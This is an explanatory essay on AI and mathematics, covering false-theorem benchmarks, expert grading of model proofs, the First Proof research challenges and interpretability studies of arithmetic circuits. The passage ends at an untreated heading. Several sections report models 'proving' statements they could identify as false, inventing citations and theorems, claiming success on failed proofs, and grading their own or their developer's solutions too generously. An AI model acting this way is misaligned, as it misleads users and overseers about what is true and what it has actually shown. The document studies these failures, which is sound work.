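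The effect does not necessarily fade as models improve. *MedEinst* (2026) tested models on medical cases altered so that the obvious diagnosis was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most accurate models on ordinary cases, gave the obvious, wrong diagnosis 60.9% of the time, more often than some weaker models.

### Questions with no answer

A change can also leave a problem with no answer at all. A common exercise gives *x* + 1/*x* = 3 and asks for *x*³ + 1/*x*³. The usual method is the identity

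*x*³ + 1/*x*³ = (*x* + 1/*x*)³ − 3(*x* + 1/*x*)

which gives 27 − 9 = 18. If the question instead states that *x* is positive and *x* + 1/*x* = 1, the identity gives 1 − 3 = −2. But the cube of a positive number is positive, so the sum cannot be −2. The conditions contradict each other, since *x* + 1/*x* is never below 2 for positive *x*. A solver who checks whether the method fits will notice this, and one who only applies it will answer −2.

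*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) removed a necessary condition from questions in GSM8K and MATH, so the right response was to point out that they could not be answered. The reasoning models of the time instead wrote very long chains of thought and often still failed to identify what was missing.

These questions are imperfect tests because a model that fills in a plausible condition may be responding sensibly, just as pupils often guess what the teacher meant when an exam question is faulty.

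### False theorems

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) avoided this ambiguity by using clear but false statements. They collected more than 600 problems from competitions held in 2025 and had GPT-5-mini turn them into plausible false theorems. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined the results and threw out those that were meaningless or too easy to spot as false, which left 504. One original problem is to find all functions on very large whole numbers that satisfy *f*(*xy* + *c*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). The only solution is zero everywhere, and the false version is to prove that there is another.

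A model failed if it "proved" the false statement. It passed if it pointed out the error, disproved the statement or recovered the true theorem. GPT-5-mini graded the responses and agreed with human graders on 95% of a sample. The table shows how often each model failed. The last two columns cover only the 321 problems that call for a proof, split by whether the model had solved the original problem.

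| Model | All problems | Original solved | Original not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.7% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5% | 33.3% | 56.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 40.0% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Grok 4 | 43.4% | 41.0% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 46.6% | 37.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.6% | 43.8% | 67.0% |
| R1-Qwen3 8B | 56.3% | 47.1% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 65.1% | 55.6% | 83.5% |
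| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 70.9% |

Most models accepted far more false statements when they could not solve the original problem, which suggests that a lack of mathematical ability is part of the cause. It cannot be the only cause, because GPT-5 "proved" about a fifth of the false statements even when it could prove the true ones.

### How much remains in 2026

The newest results come from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the testing platform MathArena. Its BrokenArXiv test asks models to prove plausible statements that contradict published results, each made by altering a result from the abstract of a mathematics paper posted between February and April 2026. A model gets full marks for rejecting the statement or admitting that it has no proof, half marks for proving something else without saying so, and usually no marks for a purported proof of the altered statement. The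 table compares these scores with scores on two tests of ordinary ability: the proof problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and research questions with a definite answer.

| Model | False statements | Olympiad proofs | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 98.2% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 95.2% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 74.4% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.2% | 60.7% | 59.8% |
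| Kimi K2.6 | 13.7% | 51.2% | 56.2% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 9.2% | 44.6% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 47.0% | 58.0% |

In May 2026 the effect was still large in every model but one, and even GPT-5.5 lost more than a quarter of the marks. Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for models from late 2026.

Ability only partly explains these scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched GPT-5.4 on the research questions but scored less than half as high on the false statements. GPT-5.5 nearly doubled GPT-5.4's score on the false statements but gained only 7 points on the research questions. Such differences probably come more from how the developers trained the models to respond than from the models' mathematical knowledge.

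### Lack of understanding or willingness to please?

Petrov and colleagues call the acceptance of false theorems sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever the user asserts. But a model could also "prove" a false theorem because it can't tell that the theorem is false. One way to tell these explanations apart is to ask the model whether the theorem is true instead of asking for a proof. *Beyond Benchmarks* did this with 56 false statements and the true statements they were based on.

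The true statements are essential, because a model that rejects everything would get full marks on the false ones. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, use a measure that such a model cannot exploit:

gap = P(answers "false" | statement is false) − P(answers "false" | statement is true)

A model that always rejects, always accepts or guesses at random has a gap of about 0. The table gives the gap for the three models that *Beyond Benchmarks* tested, assuming that every response contained a verdict.

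| Model | Score when told to prove false statements | False statements judged false | True statements judged true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 60.7% | 81.3% | 42 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 12.1% | 49.1% | 63.4% | 13 points |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 7.1% | 41.1% | 52.7% | −6 points |

The three models behave similarly when told to prove false statements, but for different reasons. Gemini could often tell true statements from false ones and still wrote proofs of the false ones. Much of its failure was therefore compliance with the instruction. Step 3.5 Flash could not tell them apart at all, and that alone could explain its proofs.

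Like Gemini, DeepSeek-V3.1 missed many errors that it could detect when told to look for them. When Petrov and colleagues told it to check each problem before solving it, its failure rate on BrokenMath fell by 34 points, to about 36%. In another experiment, they edited the conversation so that the false theorem seemed to be the model's own suggestion, and failure rates rose by up to 15.6 points. Deference to the user doesn't easily explain this increase, because the user had not proposed the theorem.

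Training can replace a habit of accepting statements with a habit of rejecting them. Cheng and colleagues trained a small model, Euston, on 3,026 pairs of true and false statements. On a test of only false statements, with disproof allowed, its score rose from 40% to 87%. On a balanced test, the gap between how often it rejected false statements and how often it rejected true ones rose from about 0 to 27.5 points, so it did get better at telling them apart. But it also rejected 51.5% of the true statements, and much of its improvement on the first test came from answering "false" more often.

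Compliance also only partly excuses the models. Any proof of a false theorem contains a false step, and even a mathematician eager to oblige would get stuck there, but the models wrote past it. If a model can identify a statement as false when asked but still "proves" it on request, it is failing to use a relevant ability it has. Similarly, ChatGPT in 2023 had the right dimension for a space of polynomials but still accepted a basis that was too small.

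Telling models to disprove true theorems would further help distinguish why they "prove" false ones. If they do whatever the user asks, they should "disprove" true theorems just as readily, but if they accept anything that sounds like a theorem, they should refuse.

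## Do the proofs hold as arguments?

A proof of a true theorem can contain false steps too, and a test that checks only the final answer won't reveal them. Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, illustrate this with a problem that asks for all functions *f* on the real numbers with

*f*(*x*² − *y*²) = *x f*(*x*) − *y f*(*y*)

In the paper's example, a model tries simple forms, finds that *f*(*x*) = *kx* works for any constant *k*, and gives that as the solution. The answer is right, but the model skips the hard part of the proof, which is showing that no other function works.

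Setting *y* = 0 gives *f*(*x*²) = *x f*(*x*), so the equation becomes *f*(*x*² − *y*²) = *f*(*x*²) − *f*(*y*²). It follows that *f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) when *a* and *b* are not negative. For such an *x*, you can then work out *f*((*x* + 1)²) in two ways:

(*x* + 1) *f*(*x* + 1) = *x f*(*x*) + *x f*(1) + *f*(*x*) + *f*(1)
*f*(*x*² + 2*x* + 1) = *x f*(*x*) + 2*f*(*x*) + *f*(1)

Comparing them gives *f*(*x*) = *x f*(1), so *f* has the form *kx*. Setting *x* = 0 in the original equation gives *f*(−*y*²) = −*f*(*y*²), which extends the result to negative numbers.

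An automatic marker that checks only the final answer gives a correct guess the same score as a proof. *Beyond Benchmarks*, for example, prompts a language model to compare the final answer with the known one and not to solve the problem itself. Ignoring the argument matters little for school word problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely, but it matters more for olympiad problems, whose answers are often easy to guess.

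### How experts grade a proof

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, graded models' proofs the way olympiads do. They gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, four times each, starting within hours of the problems' release. The four graders had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each problem out of 7 points, using a scheme fixed in advance.

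One problem asks for a proof that, for any fixed *k* and *d*, the digits of *n*ᵏ in base 2*n* are all greater than *d* once the odd number *n* is large enough. The case *k* = 2 is easy:

*n*² = ((*n* − 1)/2) × 2*n* + *n*

For odd *n*, the number *n*² written in base 2*n* has two digits, (*n* − 1)/2 and *n*, and both grow with *n*. In base 14, for example, 7² = 49 has the digits 3 and 7. A proof has to cover *n*ᵏ for every *k*. The grading scheme gave 1 point for a formula for each digit, 3 for rewriting the formula so that it is easy to bound, 2 for the bound and 1 for finishing the proof. A model that checked a few values of *k* and asserted that the pattern continues would get few points or none.

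The graders also recorded the first step that failed and why. For most solutions, they did not know which model had written them, but grading was not fully anonymous for five models added later, including the four that scored best.

### The results of early 2025

Mahdavi and colleagues used the 455 problems on the International Mathematical Olympiad's shortlists from 2009 to 2023. Seven evaluators, each with an olympiad medal or doctoral training in a relevant field, judged whether each solution was correct. Some of the problems have a definite final answer, so the researchers could compare answers and arguments directly.

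| Model | Fully correct solutions, all problems | Right final answer, where there is one | Fully correct when the final answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8% | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 3.3% | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| o1 | 1.9% | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0% | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 0% | 35.0% | 0% |

The last column probably comes from very few solutions, since 12.5% could be one in eight. The evaluators also can't have graded 455 solutions from every model, because no whole number out of 455 rounds to 3.8%, whereas 4 out of 104 does. But the gap between the last two columns is far too large for the sample sizes to matter. The shortlists had been public for years, so the models may well have trained on the solutions, yet they still could not reproduce them.

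In the USA olympiad, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models scored 2 points or less, and only one of their 168 solutions was perfect.

Both groups of graders found that the models invented facts, left crucial steps unproved and generalised from a few cases. Invented facts were the most common error for four of Mahdavi and colleagues' five models. The models used proof by example or trial and error more often in problems with a final answer, where a guess can succeed. In the USA olympiad, o3-mini often called essential steps "trivial", and Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the graders could not find. Arithmetic errors were rarely the problem, unlike in ChatGPT's work on linear algebra in 2023. All nine correct solutions to the geometry problem used long algebraic calculations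 rather than geometric ideas.

Some errors probably came from training on final answers. One problem asks for which *k* the number

(C(*n*, 0)ᵏ + C(*n*, 1)ᵏ + … + C(*n*, *n*)ᵏ) / (*n* + 1)

is whole for every positive *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. For *n* = 2 it is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is whole only when *k* is even. The hard part is to prove that every even *k* works for all *n*. The model QwQ correctly found that the even numbers satisfy the condition, but then gave the single number 2 as its final answer, apparently because its training had taught it to end with one.

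### From 30% to full marks

In July 2025, only four months after the USA olympiad, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, 2026) reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced scores of 100% on the 2026 contest. On the USA olympiad, the best AI score rose from 30% in 2025 to 98.2% in 2026, achieved by GPT-5.5. The problems were new and required full proofs, so guessing answers or remembering solutions cannot explain the rise.

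The developers changed both how they trained the models and how they used them. Google DeepMind credited its gold-medal result to reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data and to a mode in which Gemini explores several lines of argument at once. Others pair a model that writes solutions with one that checks them. They use the checker's verdicts to choose among drafts or as rewards in training. The checker can penalise a gap in a proof even when the conclusion is right.

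The early findings therefore applied to those models, not to language models in general. *Proof or Bluff?* mostly referred to "current" models, and its results could quickly become outdated, as its table showed, where the original DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.0 points and its May update 12.6. (The update came out after the problems did, so contamination may have helped.) But at the time, it was a mistake to infer from o1's or DeepSeek-R1's final answers that these models could prove things.

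### First Proof

Olympiad problems require only school mathematics, and the people who set them know that a short solution exists. The First Proof challenge of February 2026 was closer to research. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own work in *First Proof* (2026), in fields from symplectic geometry to numerical linear algebra. Many were lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger theorem. The mathematicians had proofs of about five pages or less, which they posted in encrypted form and unlocked on 13 February, about a week later. Until then anyone could try the questions with any AI system, and the systems could search the internet. The rules excluded mathematical help from people, according to Scientific American, but the organisers did not enforce them or grade the entries.

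The best public models, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, were tested without follow-up prompts and answered two of the ten questions correctly, questions 9 and 10. Question 10 was about fitting a model to data with missing entries, and the AI's method needed less computation than the one devised by Tamara Kolda, who had set the question. Kolda later found the main idea in an older paper, which the AI had not cited.

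Most of the other answers looked like finished papers but were wrong. On question 7, the models' arguments used only properties that a known counterexample also has, so no argument of that kind could work. On question 1, ChatGPT cited a short sketch of the proof, already on the author's homepage, as if it were a detailed proof. But on question 6, ChatGPT reported that it could not answer and gave a correct partial result.

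Other teams did better. Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved six of the ten questions, and Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, reported AI solutions to questions 3 and 10 that are still being audited. Some entries seem to have come from week-long conversations that mathematicians checked along the way, so the February round can't show how much the systems did alone.

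### The later rounds

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves for the second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*. Each system had one attempt per problem and no human help. Thirty experts refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and each solution had two or three referees. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Errors counted as minor if a referee would trust a specialist to fix them without a second review.

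First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third round on 14 October. This time wrong answers earned negative marks, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof. The table combines the June results with October counts from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The names of October's base models come from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). Most entrants were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to divide up a problem and check the work.

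| Round | System | Main model | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 |
| June | Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 of 10 |
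| October | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 (5 submitted) |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 of 10 |

The scores are only a rough guide to progress. ProofCouncil lost its tenth problem in June because of technical faults, which also disrupted Momus's run. The problems also differed from round to round, and for June the organisers kept only those that several leading models had failed in preliminary tests.

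One June problem shows how close a correct proof can be to template matching. Joining the ends of a paper strip after half a twist makes a Möbius band. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a proof that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper, which cannot stretch, with triangles that stretch along some edges and shrink along others. His theorem doesn't cover such bands, but its proof can be adapted. Momus applied the theorem anyway and failed. The other three systems adapted the proof and passed, though they followed the original so closely that two of them reused its labels without citing it. Adapting the proof to these bands takes more than recognising a familiar type of problem, but less than finding the original argument, which had taken Schwartz about four years.

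Another problem shows the difference between a bluff and an honest partial answer. Give several coins weights that add up to 1, and let each land heads with probability *p*. For which *p* is the total weight of the heads always at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights? With three equal weights and *p* = 0.4, at least two coins must land heads, which has probability

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

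This is less than 0.4, so the claim fails. The mathematicians who set the problem suspect that it holds up to *p* = 1/3, but could prove it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed to prove it up to 1/3, but the proof relied on two lemmas that were not in the papers it cited, and one of them would have implied a form of an open conjecture. ProofCouncil proved only special cases, including a new family, and passed.

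The referees noticed that solutions often handled routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones. In the clearest case, ChatGPT deduced the result it had to prove from a nearly identical theorem that it credited to an earlier paper, but the paper contains no such theorem. Some successes, however, went beyond known arguments. On a problem about random heat flow, ProofCouncil found a proof that differed from the human one and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees called the proof essentially flawless.

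### Four kinds of failure

In June 2026, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted the failures of First Proof's first round into four types:

- Citation fabrication: the model cites a paper or lemma that does not exist. On question 5, one attempt invented a whole paper.
- Premise smuggling: the model asserts a crucial claim without proof or citation, as if it were common knowledge.
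- Silent reformulation: the model solves an easier problem instead. Question 3 asked for a random process with a certain long-run distribution, built without using that distribution's formula. The models offered a standard recipe that takes the formula as its input.
- Local-to-global gap: the argument works on each piece but does not show that the pieces fit together. On question 8, a model smoothed a surface near its corners and along its edges, and assumed that these regions could be kept apart, although every edge ends at a corner.

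Question 1 is an example of premise smuggling. Two probability distributions are equivalent if they agree on which events have probability 0. A normal distribution is equivalent to any shifted copy of itself, because its density is positive everywhere. A uniform distribution between 0 and 1 is not, because shifting it by 1/2 raises the probability of values above 1 from 0 to 1/2.

The model was asked whether a certain random field from quantum physics, in three dimensions, stays equivalent to itself after a smooth shift. The model answered yes, but the correct answer is no. Its answer relied on the premise that this field is equivalent to a simpler one, the free field, which does stay equivalent to itself after such shifts. The answer follows from that premise, but the premise is true in two dimensions and not in three, so this looks like template matching.

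Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then had a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write eight proofs for three of the questions. All eight were wrong, and in one the model wrote that the false premise was "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". They did not confirm any citation as invented, but they found at least one unsupported crucial claim in every proof. A tool that searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" caught such claims in only four of the eight. The sample is tiny, and they chose questions already known to produce the first two types. Still, the results suggest that checking citations, a common remedy, would miss many bad proofs.

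### Can models find the errors?

A model that could spot a bad step could avoid writing it, or at least withdraw the proof. The reasoning models of early 2025 were very poor at spotting bad steps. Mahdavi and colleagues showed them correct solutions and wrong ones with obvious fallacies, first one at a time and then in pairs.

| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct one chosen from a pair |
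|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 52% | 50% | 49% |
| o3-mini | 26% | 31% | 52% |
| o1 | 31% | 39% | 50% |
| o1-mini | 36% | 45% | 46% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last column. Three of the models accepted wrong solutions more often than correct ones.

Petrov and colleagues gave their model graders more help, including the marking scheme and a verified solution. Even so, o3-mini gave its own olympiad solutions 19.5 points out of 42, while the human graders gave them 0.9. The newer o4-mini came closer to the human marks but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models. It gave its own solutions 15.9 points, compared with 8.0 from the human graders.

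*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, May 2026) presents ProofGrid, a benchmark that uses a program instead of human or AI graders to check proofs. It uses logic with no subject matter and a proof language simple enough to explain in a short prompt. To prove "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q", for example, a model can assume P, derive Q, point out the contradiction and conclude "not P". The program checks every step, overlooks small slips in notation and reports the first real error.

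The best of the 24 models did well on the basic tasks. On one basic task, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 94% of the proofs correctly, while DeepSeek 3.1 managed 49% and GPT-4.1 35%. Final-answer scores were a poor guide to proof-writing. On a harder task, o4-mini solved 6% and o3 22%, although o4-mini had slightly beaten o3 on the 2025 AIME. Models often planned a proof well but made mistakes carrying it out, and no model could solve the hardest tasks.

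ProofGrid also asked models to judge steps from their own proofs in isolation, and they often rejected inferences they had used. For example, a model might derive P from "if P then Q" and "Q" in a proof, but call the same step invalid when asked about it separately. These models had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it while writing, much like Gemini 3.1 Pro when it wrote proofs of statements it could identify as false.

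Separate checking can exploit this. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system in which Gemini 3.1 Pro's output falsely claimed that the model had solved a problem and that a known bound was too weak. Another run of Gemini, acting as verifier, found the fatal flaws. First Proof's results suggest that such checking often helps. In October, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, at a cost of $1,888 instead of $36. But ProofCouncil also used other companies' models, and MerLean, another harness built on Astra, solved three fewer problems than Astra alone.

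### Mathematicians make mistakes too

A wrong proof, however fluent, is weak evidence by itself that a model is imitating mathematics. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood pointed out the error in it, and nobody concludes that Kempe was imitating mathematics. Some of the proofs OpenAI released in October needed repairs, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls normal at the frontier of mathematics.

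The kind of error is more informative. Kempe's proof failed, but its central idea was good enough for later mathematicians to build on. In First Proof's June round, 22 of the 39 solutions failed. The editors judged that only three of these were repairable, and those would need substantial work. They rejected the other 19, though at least four of those were presented as incomplete. No mathematicians took the same test, so nobody knows how their failed attempts would compare.

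Imitation is a good explanation for the invented theorem that restated the problem. That solution had a citation and a deduction, like a proof, but no argument where one was needed. But in the same round, with the same instructions, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also wrote two proofs that the editors judged essentially flawless, so the invented theorem is little evidence of how the model produced its other proofs.

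Mathematicians also tend to know when they are stuck. The graders of the 2025 USA olympiad noted that human contestants usually have a clear sense of whether they have solved a problem, whereas the models almost always claimed success. First Proof's October round used negative marks to test whether models could recognize when they had failed. Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined to answer five of the ten problems, but two of the five solutions it submitted were wrong.

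## What models compute inside

A model's written proof reveals little about how the model arrived at it, and its answer to a sum reveals even less. The model may have used a procedure that works for all numbers or relied on many narrow cues that each work for some. Both can give the same answers over a limited range of problems, so researchers have looked inside the networks to tell them apart. Most have studied arithmetic, where they know in advance what a general procedure would look like.

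### Reading a network

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. Each token has a list of numbers, called its activations, which every layer updates. Attention heads copy information from one token to another. Each neuron computes one number from a single token's activations, and that number determines how strongly the neuron changes those activations.

Researchers can see these numbers, but the numbers have no labels. Probing is one way to find out what they represent. Researchers record the activations while the model reads many problems, then fit a simple formula that predicts some fact from them, such as the last digit of the answer. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) points out that the parts of a transformer also read activations through weighted sums,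 so later layers could use whatever a linear probe finds. Finding a fact with a probe does not show that later layers use it.

To find out, researchers alter the activations and watch the output. In activation patching, they run the model on two similar problems and copy some activations from one run into the other. For example, one story about 5 apples and 3 apples might call for 5 + 3 and another for 5 − 3. Let *D* be the model's score for the answer 8 minus its score for 2. The effect of copying activations from the addition story into the subtraction story is

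effect = (*D* after patching − *D* for subtraction) / (*D* for addition − *D* for subtraction)

If *D* is 4 for addition and −4 for subtraction, and the patch raises it from −4 to 2, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. An effect near 1 means the copied activations carry almost everything that distinguishes the two problems. In a related technique, ablation, researchers switch off part of the network, or set its activations to their average values, and measure how much worse the model performs.

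A circuit is a small set of heads and neurons that together do a task. Researchers find one by patching or ablating many parts in turn, and check it by switching off the rest of the network.

### Addition on a circle

The best-understood circuit is in a tiny transformer that only adds. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on addition modulo 113, which keeps the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of these right, but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

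The network had learned to place each number on a circle. Let *P* be the modulus and *w* = 2π*k*/*P* for some whole number *k*. The number *a* then corresponds to the angle *wa*, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. Going all the way round the circle changes nothing, just as adding *P* changes nothing. The network first converts *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of their angles, then combines them:

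cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, it gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is 0 or a whole number of turns, which happens here when *c* is the right answer.

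Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with *k* = 1. One step on the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. For 5, the cosine is −0.22 and the sine −0.97. For 4, they are −0.90 and −0.43. The identities give −0.22 and 0.97 for the sum, which is the position of 2 on the circle. The scores are:

| *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

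The network answers 2, which is right because 9 leaves remainder 2.

With 113 numbers on one circle, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. On the circle with *k* = 14, for example, a number 8 away from the right answer scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With all five weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores 1.4, while the right answer scores 5.

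Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account in several ways. The activations rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed, and almost all the waves had one of the five frequencies. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When the researchers replaced those neurons with their formulas, accuracy did not change. They could also see the angle-sum identity in the activations. For *k* = 14, the part of the network that should compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) computed roughly

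44.6 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and the identity requires the two coefficients to be equal. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the error, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

They then used the five frequencies to track the network's training. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. From then until about pass 9,400, the circuit for adding angles grew steadily, though accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. The training included a small penalty on large parameters, and the general method needed smaller parameters than memorising did. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never generalised. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats grokking as a competition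 between a memorising circuit and a general one.

At pass 8,000, the network already had most of a general procedure in place, but a test of its answers alone would have suggested pure memorisation.

Researchers have since found related methods in other small networks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies multiplication modulo a prime, which earlier researchers had thought messier than addition. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so 5 × 4 can be written as 3⁵ × 3⁴ = 3⁹. Because 3⁶ = 1, this equals 3³, which is 6. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents, and the network adds these on circles. Earlier analyses had looked for waves in the numbers instead of in the exponents. A network can therefore seem disordered only because researchers have described it in the wrong terms.

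### A bag of heuristics

Commercial language models see a great deal of arithmetic in training, but their developers don't train them only to add. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated how such models calculate. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with no chain of thought. In Llama 3 8B, every number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one step.

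A circuit found by patching accounted for 96% of Llama 3 8B's performance on arithmetic. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the final position, where neurons in the later layers produced the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough to do this.

They then plotted when each neuron was active. Many neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers, and some of these directly raised the scores of answers that fit the pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron responded to differences between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. If other neurons favoured numbers ending in 8, that would leave 158, 168 and 178, and a neuron for results below 165 would then single out 158, the right answer. The researchers call each of these rules a heuristic. Using an automatic test, they matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one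 type of heuristic.

Removing all the neurons for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems where that heuristic applied. The loss was smaller on other problems. Each answer relied on several heuristics at once, so accuracy did not collapse. Removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen because they should matter for a particular problem, was enough to bring Pythia's accuracy close to zero.

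Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They also examined saved copies of Pythia from different stages of its training to see whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. The heuristics built up gradually, and removing them ruined accuracy even in the earliest copy tested, so they were probably the main method by then. That copy was already good at arithmetic, so the test does not show how the ability first appeared.

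The researchers chose the types of heuristic by eye and acknowledged that people tend to see familiar categories. They also noted that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

### Addition on a helix

A few months later, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) described an algorithm for addition in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

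They found that the models represent a number *a* by its size and by its position on four circles, which take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to go round. This gives nine quantities, *a* itself and

cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. A number's position on the circle with 10 steps gives its last digit, and its position on the circle with 2 steps shows whether it is even.

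To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then patched in activations for the right one. They tried three patches: the real activations, a version rebuilt from the nine quantities, and a general statistical summary of the same size, built without assuming any circular structure. The table shows how much each patch raised the score of the right answer.

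| Task | Real activations | Helix | General summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of *a* after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activations. It did worse than the general summary on three of the other tasks, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

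In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices together at the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models add by rotating around circles, as Nanda's network does. But they could not isolate the step that turns the helices for *a* and *b* into one for *a* + *b*. They suspect it uses the angle-sum identities, which Nanda and colleagues found in their small network. They also say rotation may be only one of several methods the models use together.

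### 36 + 59

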